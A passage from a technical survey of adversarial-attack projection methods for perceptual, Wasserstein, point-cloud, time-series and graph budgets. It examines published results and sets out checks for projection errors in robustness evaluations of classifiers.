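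| Perceptual PGD | 38.5% | 0% | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| Fast Lagrangian attack | 56.8% | 41.6% | 3.5% | 73.8% |
| Lagrangian attack | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| PyGRANSO with folding | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 0.6% |

The fast Lagrangian attack often exceeds the budget because it raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single round and has no final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues warned against using it for evaluation.

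The LPIPS budget of 0.5 makes this an easy test. Liang and colleagues later searched for the smallest LPIPS change on 85 images with the same network, and every distance they found was well below 0.5, so an effective attack should succeed on every image. ALMA's median of 0.011 on three other ImageNet networks also suggests that the budget is generous. The comparison shows Perceptual PGD's failures clearly, but a smaller budget would be needed to show whether the Lagrangian attack or the solver is stronger.

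### Whether PGD is limited to Lp norms

In 2022, Liang and colleagues wrote that PGD can handle only L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks because it relies on projection formulas. Their own comparison includes a counterexample, Perceptual PGD, which projects onto an LPIPS ball. In 2023, they wrote more cautiously that existing methods mostly handle those three norms.

A projection can be computed without a closed-form formula. Dual projection for transport plans dates from 2020, and the nuclear-norm projection takes one matrix decomposition. The multiplier recipe works even for the L1.5 and L8 norms, whose balls are convex. Liang and colleagues used these two norms to demonstrate their solver's generality.

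The practical difficulty is real, though. Standard attack packages don't include these projections, and someone has to derive and test one for each new distance. For LPIPS, the available projections are approximate, and the attack that uses them at every step is weak. The statement is therefore a fair description of off-the-shelf software, but the method itself doesn't have this limit.

The solver also needs tuning. On a CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, it reduced accuracy to 68.2% with the margin loss but only to 88.7% with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD reduced it to 67.7% and 69.4%, respectively. Liang and colleagues attribute the solver's weak result to the scaling of cross-entropy, whose gradient grows as the attack progresses.

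### When to project

| Method | Cost | Tuning | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with exact projection | One forward and one backward pass per iteration, plus the projection | Step size | Every image is within budget |
| Frank-Wolfe | The same passes, plus one call to the oracle | Little with a fixed schedule; entropy weight for transport | Every image is within budget if the ball is convex, before any clipping to the pixel range |
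| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | Five rounds, with extra passes to measure distance | Range of λ and step schedule | Within budget only after the final projection |
| ALMA | One forward and one backward pass per iteration, plus the distance and its gradient | Size of the first step and averaging of μ | Any error found gives an upper limit on the smallest distance |
| PyGRANSO with folding | About ten times as long as Auto-PGD on Lp norms | Choice and clipping of the loss, restarts, tolerances | Reports constraint violation and closeness to a local optimum |

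For a fixed budget and a convex ball, an exact projection is usually the better choice if it is fast. Exact projection gave the strongest Wasserstein attack, and general solvers offer little extra strength where a good projection exists. For example, with the margin loss and an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 81.06% and PyGRANSO reduced it to 81.02%. The difference in speed between projection and general solvers matters most in adversarial training.

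The choice between Frank-Wolfe and PGD is less clear for the nuclear norm. Frank-Wolfe avoids most of the singular value decomposition, but for ordinary images the decomposition is a small part of each iteration, and the MNIST results show that PGD can be stronger. It is practical to run both in an evaluation, with a tuned step size for PGD.

For LPIPS and other non-convex distances, the evidence favours searching with a penalty or a solver, then bisecting briefly toward the original image to enforce the budget. ALMA suits evaluations that need each image's robustness radius, because one run covers every budget. PyGRANSO is too slow for training but useful as a second check. On ImageNet-100 with an L2 budget of 4.7, Auto-PGD with two losses reduced accuracy to 40.86%, and also counting PyGRANSO's successful attacks lowered it to 40.46%.

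## Point clouds, time series and graphs

An attack on an image can subtract the original from the altered version pixel by pixel. This comparison is unsuitable for point clouds, because their points have no fixed order, and for time series, because they can stay recognisable when an event comes slightly earlier or later. Graphs pose a different problem, because an edge either exists or doesn't, so an attack can't change it slightly.

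### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

A point cloud is a list of positions in space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. Swapping two entries in the list leaves the shape unchanged, but the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists can be large. The experiments below mostly use ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of chairs, aeroplanes and other objects in 40 classes, with 1,024 points per object.

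Chamfer and Hausdorff distance avoid this problem by matching each altered point x′ᵢ with its nearest original point:

rᵢ = min over j of ‖x′ᵢ − xⱼ‖₂.

The Chamfer distance is the average of the rᵢ, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest. (Two-sided versions also match each original point with its nearest altered point.)

For example, let the original point cloud be four points in a row, (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with the third coordinate omitted.

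| Altered points | Distances rᵢ | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (2, 0), (3, 0.5) | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Every point raised by 0.15 | 0.15 each | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The first two points swapped | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

Chamfer distance doesn't distinguish one large outlier from a slight shift of the whole object. In a cloud of 1,024 points, moving one point by 0.5 adds less than 0.0005 to the distance. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) adds a Hausdorff term to its attack, GeoA³, for this reason.

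Both distances have kinks where a point's nearest neighbour changes. As a point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), its rᵢ rises to 0.5 halfway and then falls back to zero. A penalty on the distance therefore pulls the point towards (0, 0) in the first half of the move and towards (1, 0) in the second. The Hausdorff distance is also a maximum, so it has the same problem with ties as L-infinity.

### Penalties and projections for point clouds

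*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) used squared versions of both distances for an attack that adds points to an object. Euclidean distance doesn't work for this attack because the original and altered clouds have different numbers of points. The attack places the new points on top of existing ones that strongly influence the classifier, then shifts them to minimise a classification loss plus λ times the distance. A ten-step search finds a suitable λ for each object.

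The attack produced the chosen wrong label for all 2,250 combinations of object and target, whether it penalized Hausdorff or Chamfer distance. The Hausdorff penalty left an average of 88 added points more than 0.01 from the object. The Chamfer penalty left an average of 51, but with more obvious outliers.

An attack can also project each point back onto the object's surface. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) represents the surface as a mesh of triangles. The projection drops each altered point perpendicularly onto the plane of the triangle it came from, then clips it to the triangle's edges. The shape stays the same and only the spacing of the points changes. On PointNet, a widely used point-cloud classifier, this cut the attack's success rate from 90.1% to 26.0%. Raising the step size helped little, and success levelled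 off at 30% to 40%.

Their follow-up, Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, allowed points to leave the surface by up to τ. This is a Hausdorff budget measured from the surface S instead of from the original points, so sliding along the surface costs nothing. If s is the nearest surface point to an altered point p, and p is more than τ away, the projection is

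p → s + τ·(p − s)/‖p − s‖₂.

For a flat triangle at height zero and τ = 0.05, a point above the triangle's interior at (0.2, 0.3, 0.12) moves down to (0.2, 0.3, 0.05). The projection is exact even when the allowed region is not convex, because a point at distance r from the surface must travel at least r − τ to enter the region, and the projection moves it exactly that far. Each point has its own limit, so the attack can project the points separately.

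A one-sided Chamfer budget would also have a simple exact projection, although both groups used Chamfer distance only as a penalty. The attack would project the list of distances rᵢ onto an L1 ball, then move each point straight toward its nearest original point until it reached its new distance. In the example with distances (0, 0.1, 0, 0.5), a Chamfer budget of 0.1 allows a total distance of 0.4, so the projected distances are (0, 0, 0, 0.4). This removes the small change and keeps most of the outlier, whereas a Hausdorff budget of 0.3 would give (0, 0.1, 0, 0.3).

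Outliers also appear in practice under Chamfer limits. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) combined a Chamfer penalty with a limit of 30 cm. Few points moved, but those that did moved far. Because the limit applied to the average, individual points could move more than 30 cm.

The follow-up by Liu and colleagues compared projection with a Chamfer penalty on three classifiers. The table gives success rates in per cent, with and without a defence that removes outlying points before classification.

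| Classifier and defence | Gradient steps only | Chamfer penalty | Projection, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.1 | 100.0 | 89.8 |
| PointNet++ | 100.0 | 97.7 | 98.8 |
| DGCNN | 42.0 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| PointNet, outliers removed | 56.9 | 49.3 | 46.9 |
| PointNet++, outliers removed | 44.4 | 62.9 | 29.6 |
| DGCNN, outliers removed | 22.6 | 46.8 | 18.4 |

The large gap on DGCNN probably has little to do with the projection, because gradient steps without any projection did almost as badly. The projected attack took 20 steps with a total Euclidean length of 1. If that movement is spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point moves only 0.03, which is less than τ. The penalty attack had no cap on its total movement, and it searched for the best λ. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that comparing attacks with and without this search is unfair.

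Recent attacks mostly use Chamfer and Hausdorff distance to score results or guide the search rather than as budgets. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets an L-infinity budget of 0.16 for objects that fit in a cube of side 1. Its SubAttack method splits the points into four random groups. At each iteration, it tries a step on all 15 combinations of groups and keeps the one that best balances lower classification loss with lower distortion. The distortion measure includes both distances.

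SubAttack, GeoA³ and the older attack by Xiang and colleagues all succeeded on every object against PointNet. SubAttack's average Chamfer distance was 0.00008 and it took about one second per object, compared with 0.00066 and 97 seconds for GeoA³. GeoA³ had the lower Hausdorff distance, 0.0056 against 0.0072. Because every attack always succeeded, the results compare their distortion but don't show how accurate the classifier would be at a fixed Chamfer or Hausdorff budget.

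*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) also measures both distances after generating its examples. The attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) still drags altered points back towards the surface.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two time series after stretching or compressing parts of them to line up similar values. For series x and z, it fills a table of costs with the rule

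Cᵢⱼ = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min(Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ, Cᵢ,ⱼ₋₁, Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁).

The distance is the entry in the last corner. The cells that lead there form the alignment path, which pairs every value in one series with at least one value in the other.

Take x = (0, 0, 1, 0) and z = (0, 1, 0, 0), which contain the same spike one step apart.

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 1 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
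| x₂ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The DTW distance between the two series is zero, although their Euclidean distance is 1.41. Their average, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), is at a DTW distance of 1 from x. A DTW ball around x with a radius below 1 therefore contains both series but not their average, so DTW balls need not be convex.

The minimum over paths is also why the DTW ball has no simple projection. If DTW sums squared differences, the series z whose sum along a given path stays within the limit form an ellipsoid, or an empty set if no series can meet the limit along that path. The DTW ball is the union of these ellipsoids. An exact projection would have to find the nearest point in each of them, and two series of ten steps already have about 1.5 million possible paths.

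### Attacking along a random path

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) avoids the minimum over alignment paths by choosing one path P at random and keeping it for the whole attack. The total distance along P can't be lower than the DTW distance, which is the smallest total over all paths. An altered series whose total along P is within the limit is therefore inside the DTW ball.

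Using a single path also saves computation. For a series of 405 steps, as in Belkhouja and colleagues' Heartbeat dataset, the full table has 164,025 cells, but a path visits at most 809. Different paths lead to different adversarial examples, so the attack can search several parts of the ball. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude paths that stray far from the diagonal, because these can produce series that no longer resemble the original.

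The attack minimises

label loss + α₁·(cost along P) − α₂·(cost along the diagonal).

The label loss falls until the target class leads every other class by 5 points. The diagonal pairs each time step with itself, so the last term rewards changes that are large when measured step by step. The term is meant to find examples that Euclidean attacks would miss.

This formula doesn't enforce a budget, and its last term can cancel the penalty for moving away from the original. Suppose P pairs an altered value z with an original value of 0, while the original value at the same time step is 1. With both weights at 0.5, as in the main attack experiments, the two distance terms add up to 0.5·(|z| − |z − 1|). This equals −0.5 for every z ≤ 0, so z = −10 is penalized no more than z = 0. The published algorithm also has no final check against the budget, though computing the exact DTW distance once at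 the end would provide one. Alternatively, with squared costs, PGD could project onto the ellipsoid for the chosen path by bisecting on a multiplier.

When the attack had access to the network, it produced the chosen label for every input in the five main datasets. It had no fixed budget, however, so this success rate is weak evidence of how robust the networks are. Belkhouja and colleagues also tested the attack without access to the networks, which were LSTMs, a type designed for sequences. These gave the chosen label for 65% to 98% of the examples, depending on the dataset, and for 55% to 93% after adversarial training with ordinary PGD. However, one of the standard LSTMs classified only 26% of unaltered inputs correctly.

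Adversarial training with the DTW attack raised accuracy on DTW examples from the Heartbeat dataset to 96%, compared with 20% after training on randomly warped series. But the DTW-trained network classified only 75% of unaltered Heartbeat recordings correctly. Its higher accuracy under attack suggests that the attack wasn't aimed at the retrained network. In related tests, Belkhouja and colleagues reused examples that had fooled the original network, which are easier to withstand than a new attack on the retrained one.

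A smoothed version, soft-DTW, replaces the minimum in the recursion with a differentiable approximation, but it still needs the whole table. *Soft-MSM* (2026) extends this kind of smoothing to another alignment distance, which penalizes warping. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) presents a companion method that trains networks against changes measured with a global alignment kernel instead of DTW.

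Most recent time-series attacks don't use an alignment distance. *GENADA* (2026) lists the fast gradient sign method and PGD among the standard baselines. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) attacks particle-accelerator signals, limiting the change at each time step with an L-infinity budget. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) confines changes to shapelets, short segments that help distinguish the classes. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), a defence, adapts randomised smoothing to give the first robustness certificates under DTW for anomaly detection.

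### Fractional edge flips

Graph neural networks often classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and links. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) attacks these networks by adding or removing edges. The budget ε is the maximum number of edges changed.

A real flip is all or nothing, so the attack gives each possible flip a fraction sᵢ between 0 and 1. A missing edge receives weight sᵢ, and an existing edge keeps weight 1 − sᵢ. The network can process this weighted graph, so PGD can use its gradient. The allowed set is

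0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, with Σ sᵢ ≤ ε.

If a gradient step has produced the values aᵢ, the exact projection is

sᵢ = min(max(aᵢ − λ, 0), 1).

This has the same form as the later projection for L1 budgets and the pixel range, with every original value set to zero. Bisection again finds the multiplier λ that brings the total down to ε.

Suppose an attack considers five possible flips with a budget of 2, and a step has produced a = (1.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2).

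| Trial λ | Fractions after shifting and clipping | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | (0.65, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 |
| 0.325 | (0.975, 0.575, 0.175, 0, 0) | 1.725 |
| 0.1625 | (1, 0.7375, 0.3375, 0, 0) | 2.075 |
| limit: 0.2 | (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | 2 |

If these are the final fractions, the attack must still turn them into a real graph. Xu and colleagues treat each fraction as the probability of making that flip and draw 20 random graphs. They discard those over budget and, from the rest, keep the one that causes the most errors. In the example, each draw has four possible outcomes.

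| Edges flipped | Probability | Within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 49% | Yes |
| 1 only | 21% | Yes, with one flip unused |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 21% | No |
| 1 and 3 | 9% | Yes |

The projection limits only the expected number of flips, so when many fractions add up to the full budget, close to half the draws exceed it.

### The loss from rounding

The projection is exact, but the set it projects onto includes graphs with fractional flips, which can't exist, so the attack can reach a loss that no real graph within the budget matches. Suppose each flip raises the loss by the square root of its fraction, and the fractions can sum to at most 1. Four flips of 0.25 each raise the loss by 4 × 0.5 = 2. A single complete flip raises it by only 1, so rounding loses half the gain.

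Even with this loss, the attack was stronger than the alternatives of 2019. On the Cora citation network, with a budget of 5% of the existing edges, it raised a graph convolutional network's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy attack. On the Citeseer citation network, PGD with a margin loss raised the error rate from 28.9% to 37.1%, compared with 34.6% for the greedy attack.

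Rounding at every iteration would be worse because it can erase updates. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of an edge whose value rises from 0 to 0.2 and then rounds back to 0. PGD₀ has the same problem with pixel counts. The 2026 attack instead updates unrestricted values, maps them to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and projects to whole edges only at the end.

The final rounding can also be deterministic. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the flips with the largest fractions, up to the budget. In the five-edge example, this selects flips 1 and 2. This method uses the whole budget without repeated draws, but it tests only one graph, which may not be the most harmful.

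*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) relaxes flips of binary node features differently. Each complete flip changes a feature by 1 or −1, so the number of flips equals the squared Euclidean length of the change. The method replaces the count with a Euclidean budget, then greedily converts the solution into whole flips. This relaxation is looser than limiting the sum of the absolute changes. With a budget of four flips, it allows 100 changes of 0.2 each, which would count as 20 flips under a limit on the sum.

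### Larger graphs

The number of possible edge flips grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, has about 194 million. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacking it with ordinary PGD takes around 20 GB of memory.

Their alternative, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of possible flips:

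1. Compute gradients and take a step for the flips in the block only.
2. Shift and clip the fractions so that their total stays within budget.
3. Keep the flips with promising fractions and replace the rest with new random ones.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing flips and refine the final block.
5. Sample a real graph within budget.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes drawing several samples in the last step and returning the best one. PR-BCD reduces memory use but still has the rounding problem. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the relaxation error, which an attacker can do by comparing the loss before and after sampling.

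They also tested a greedy version, GR-BCD, which makes complete flips as it goes, so it needs no rounding. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Cora ML, a version of the Cora graph, with a budget of 10% of the edges. All the attacks targeted the undefended network, and the last column gives the accuracy on the resulting graphs of a network that combines neighbours' features more robustly.

| Attack | Undefended network | Defended network (Soft Median PPRGo) |
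|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| PGD on all possible flips | 66.2 | 76.9 |
| PR-BCD | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| GR-BCD | 62.2 | 78.1 |

Searching in blocks barely weakened the attack here. The greedy attack did best on the network it targeted. Rounding may have weakened the other two, but the greedy attack also used a different loss function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. On a shopping network with 2.4 million nodes, PR-BCD pushed accuracy below 60% by changing roughly 2% of the edges.

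Newer work both extends PR-BCD and tries to replace it. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts it to graphs in which several edges can join the same two nodes, as when one account pays another repeatedly. The attack rewires edges, so each block contains some of the edges and, for each edge, some of the nodes it could connect to. Each block must contain at least as many edges as the budget allows the attacker to rewire.

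*EvA* (2025) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. For large graphs, it divides the nodes under attack into groups and attacks the groups one after another, giving each a share of the budget based on its number of edges. This makes the search smaller, but the shares are fixed in advance, so the attack can't move unused edge flips to a group where they would do more damage.

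## How projection errors distort robustness measurements

A projection error weakens the attack if it leaves the image too far inside the distance ball or at a poor point on its boundary, so the model looks more robust than it is. If the image lands outside the ball, the perturbation is larger than the threat model allows, and the model looks less robust than it is.

### Three errors, two directions

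Suppose a test set has ten images. The smallest change that fools the model has size 0.1 for the first image, 0.2 for the second, and so on up to 1.0. With a budget of 0.5, a perfect attack fools the model on five images, so the true adversarial accuracy is 50%.

| Result of the projection | Images that fool the model | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every image at the best point within budget | 5 | 50% |
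| Every image at 60% of the budget | 3 | 70% |
| Every image 40% over budget | 7 | 30% |
| Full budget, but in a direction that needs 25% more change | 4 | 60% |

Measuring each finished image's distance from its original would reveal unused budget and overruns, but not a poor direction, because images made by moving in a poor direction are still exactly 0.5 from their originals. Errors can also cancel. An attack that moves in the poor direction and exceeds the budget by 25% would give the correct 50%, although all its images are invalid.

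With overruns, the measured accuracy is also no longer an upper bound on the true accuracy. Discarding the invalid images restores the bound, but in the example with a 40% overrun this would remove all seven successes and give an accuracy of 100%. A better fix is to move each invalid image back toward the original until it is within budget, then check its label again.

### Defences trained on a weak attack

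These errors also affect adversarial training, because the model learns from the images the attack produces. In 2020, Wu and colleagues tested this by attacking networks that Wong and colleagues had trained with projected Sinkhorn, the approximate projection that uses little of its budget. They compared these networks with their own, which they had trained with the Frank-Wolfe attack on transport plans. The tables give accuracy in per cent under projected Sinkhorn at its 2019 setting and under the exact dual projection.

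| MNIST network | No attack | Sinkhorn, ε = 0.1 | Dual, ε = 0.1 | Sinkhorn, ε = 0.5 | Dual, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.9 | 96.5 | 63.4 | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained with projected Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 95.0 | 1.1 | 86.5 | 0.6 |
| Trained with Frank-Wolfe | 95.8 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 90.5 | 59.7 |

| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Sinkhorn, ε = 0.001 | Dual, ε = 0.001 | Sinkhorn, ε = 0.005 | Dual, ε = 0.005 |
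|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 85.7 | 3.4 |
| Trained with projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 42.2 |
| Trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 56.8 |

On MNIST, training with the weak attack was worse than no defence. At a radius of 0.1, the Sinkhorn-trained network kept 1.1% accuracy under dual projection, while the ordinary network kept 63.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training raised accuracy at a radius of 0.005 from 3.4% to 42.2%. The Frank-Wolfe attack lowered that figure to 41.2%.

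The two kinds of training differ in radius as well as projection. Wong and colleagues let the training radius grow to 2.1 on MNIST and 0.38 on CIFAR-10, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed it at 0.3 and 0.005. Training with larger radii would normally favour the Sinkhorn-trained networks at the radii in the tables. But when Wu and colleagues tried training radii of 0.4 and 0.5 on MNIST, their training collapsed. A nominal radius of 2.1 was probably workable only because the attack's perturbations were much smaller than it allowed.

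The Frank-Wolfe networks also overfit somewhat to their training attack. At a radius of 0.5, the MNIST network scored 66.8% under Frank-Wolfe and 59.7% under dual projection. On the ordinary network, the two attacks differed by only 0.1 percentage points. An evaluation should therefore include an attack that the defence didn't train on.

Wu and colleagues describe 59.7% as the accuracy against all three attacks, but it equals the lowest of the three separate accuracies. Counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack could give a lower figure.

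### Leaving out the projection during training

Laidlaw and colleagues argued that omitting the projection from perceptual training has the same effect as increasing the budget. If so, the network trained with the projection at an LPIPS budget of 0.5 should behave like the one trained without it at 0.4. The table gives their full results on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy under each attack, % | No projection, 0.5 | Projection, 0.5 | No projection, 0.4 |
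|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| L-infinity | 30.2 | 35.7 | 31.1 |
| L2 | 34.9 | 38.5 | 36.3 |
| StAdv (spatial) | 46.4 | 17.9 | 10.3 |
| ReColorAdv (colour) | 71.0 | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| All four of these attacks | 21.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Perceptual PGD | 13.1 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Lagrangian attack | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The last two columns are close for unaltered images, for the four attacks combined and for Perceptual PGD. They differ more for the four individual attacks. The network trained with the projection did better against each one, by 2.2 (L2) to 7.6 (StAdv) percentage points.

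Adding the projection at a budget of 0.5 raised the network's accuracy under the L-infinity, L2 and colour attacks but lowered it under StAdv, from 46.4% to 17.9%. The StAdv drop caused the steep fall in combined accuracy. The average over the four attacks fell much less, from 45.6% to 41.4%.

The results therefore support the idea that leaving out the projection enlarges the effective budget, but a change of budget doesn't explain the whole pattern. The table gives only one result per setting, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Measuring the LPIPS distances of the training images would test the explanation more directly.

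### Why budgets under different distances don't compare

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. None of the balls they define contains another. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of 96, both far over budget. Changing one value by 0.5 is within the L1 and L2 budgets but about 16 times the L-infinity budget. If a model scores 40% in one ball and 50% in another, the difference may come from the attacks, the model or the sizes of the balls.

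*Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 workshop paper by Liang, Liang and colleagues, reports that an L1 attack with a budget of 1,200 reduced two ImageNet-100 networks to zero accuracy, including a perceptually trained network from Laidlaw and colleagues. The paper presents this as evidence that perceptual training doesn't carry over to L1 attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's formulas, the budget is 30 times the L1 budget of 40 that Scionis and colleagues use as their reference for ImageNet. Almost any network would probably fail against an attack that large, so the result is weak evidence about perceptual training in particular.

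Even LPIPS budgets aren't comparable if different networks compute the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the average distance of images from their four CIFAR-10 test attacks as 1.13 with AlexNet, but 0.88 with a perceptually trained ResNet-50. They trained one network with an AlexNet budget of 1.0 and another with a budget of 0.5 measured by the network itself. The average test image was 13% over the AlexNet budget and 76% over the self-measured one.

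The AlexNet version had looked better, with 27.8% accuracy under the four attacks combined, compared with 21.9% for the other version. When its budget was reduced to 0.7, its accuracy fell to 16.7%, so the larger budget had produced much of the original advantage. The paper describes the average test image as about 80% over the smaller budget, but dividing 1.13 by 0.7 puts it 61% over.

### Asking people what they can see

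One way to put different distances on a common scale is to match how visible their changes are. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw an original ImageNet-100 image and an altered one in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. The worker then judged whether the two were the same or different.

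The study covered seven attacks at three budgets each. Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 judgements per budget, but their total of 14,000 averages about 670 per budget. They also included pairs of identical images, which workers called different 4.1% of the time.

| Attack | Judged different, small budget | Medium | Large | Attack success, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% | 11% | 39% | 44.3% |
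| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% | 59.0% |
| JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% | 30.8% |
| Perceptual PGD | 7% | 9% | 25% | 68.6% |
| Lagrangian attack | 14% | 27% | 45% | 98.4% |

Each attack's success rate comes from networks trained against that attack. The medium colour changes were visible almost four times as often as the medium L-infinity ones, so Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that budgets with the same label have similar visibility is only roughly true.

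They then compared these percentages with the average LPIPS distance for each attack and budget. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network matched the workers' judgments better than L2 distance did.

This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank groups of images by visibility, but weaker evidence that an LPIPS bound strictly limits visibility in each image, because averaging over many pairs hides the cases where LPIPS and people disagree. For example, the two perceptual attacks both had an AlexNet budget of 0.5 at the medium setting, but workers noticed the changes in 9% of the Perceptual PGD pairs and 27% of the Lagrangian ones. Perceptual PGD may have left more of its budget unused, or the Lagrangian attack may have found changes that AlexNet underestimates. Comparing the measured distances of the two sets of images would help separate these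 explanations.

### LPIPS as a common scale

The study didn't include Wasserstein attacks. *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?* (Bezirganyan, 2023) tested whether LPIPS could be used to compare Wasserstein attacks with Lp attacks. The attacks targeted a VGG network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

For comparison, Bezirganyan added the changes made to some images to other images and clipped the results to the pixel range. Only those that the network still classified correctly were kept. If LPIPS measures only visibility, these images should have about the same scores as the adversarial ones. The test measured how far the scores would have to shift, on average, for the two distributions to match.

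For L-infinity PGD, the gap was 0.181 when LPIPS used VGG-16, but only 0.005 to 0.007 with other networks. For two Wasserstein attacks, the gap with other networks ranged from 0.157 to 0.513. Bezirganyan concluded that LPIPS is also fooled by Wasserstein attacks and can't serve as a common scale, so comparisons still need human surveys.

The large gaps may also arise because clipping distorts a transport perturbation when it is applied to a different image. A transport attack moves brightness already in the image. Suppose it moves 0.5 from a bright pixel to a dark neighbour. If the same change is applied to an image where the first pixel is black, clipping cancels the subtraction but keeps the addition, so the image gains brightness. Clipping distorts an L-infinity change of at most 0.05 per pixel much less. The comparison images may therefore have looked different from the Wasserstein examples,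 a possibility Bezirganyan acknowledges.

Some of the results support LPIPS. Among images from the attack by Hu and colleagues, those with LPIPS scores below 0.2 were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while those above 0.2 had obvious changes. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that LPIPS works for Wasserstein attacks, but it doesn't prove that LPIPS fails for them. A human study that includes both kinds of attack would be a better test.

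Matching attacks by success rate doesn't solve the problem either. To match PGD's success rate of about 99%, Bezirganyan used a Wasserstein radius of 0.0335 for the Frank-Wolfe attack and 0.321, almost ten times as large, for the attack by Hu and colleagues. A weaker attack needs a larger budget to reach the same success rate, so radii chosen this way depend on the strength of each attack.

### Checking a custom projection

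The following checks cover all three errors. The early ones need only a small sample of images.

1. Recompute the distance of each finished image with separate code. For a transport distance, this means solving the linear program, as Wu and colleagues did for 100 MNIST images. The check should use the saved image, after any clipping and rounding.

2. Report the share of images over budget, the largest excess and the average budget used. The average should cover images on which the attack failed, because many attacks stop as soon as they succeed. In the MNIST check, dual projection used 89% of the budget after the pixel-range correction and Frank-Wolfe 80%, compared with 22% for projected Sinkhorn.

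3. Project points with known answers, including some inside the ball, which should not move. Projected Sinkhorn failed this test on random 400-pixel images.

4. Raise the radius until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy should never rise on the way, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. If it levels off above zero even when the ball is large enough to turn the image into another class, the attack is failing.

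5. Vary the step size by factors of ten. If only very large steps make progress, the projection is probably cancelling the small ones.

6. Run a solver of a different kind, such as a penalty method or a general constrained solver. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

For a convex ball, there is also a direct test for landing at the wrong point on the boundary. If p is the exact projection of w, then every feasible point z satisfies

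(w − p)·(z − p) ≤ 0.

In the earlier ellipse, w = (2, 2) and radial projection gives p = (0.894, 0.894). With z = (1.386, 0.721), the left side is about 0.35, so p can't be the nearest point. Trying many feasible points z can expose an error but can't prove that a projection is exact. The test also doesn't apply to LPIPS, whose balls may not be convex.

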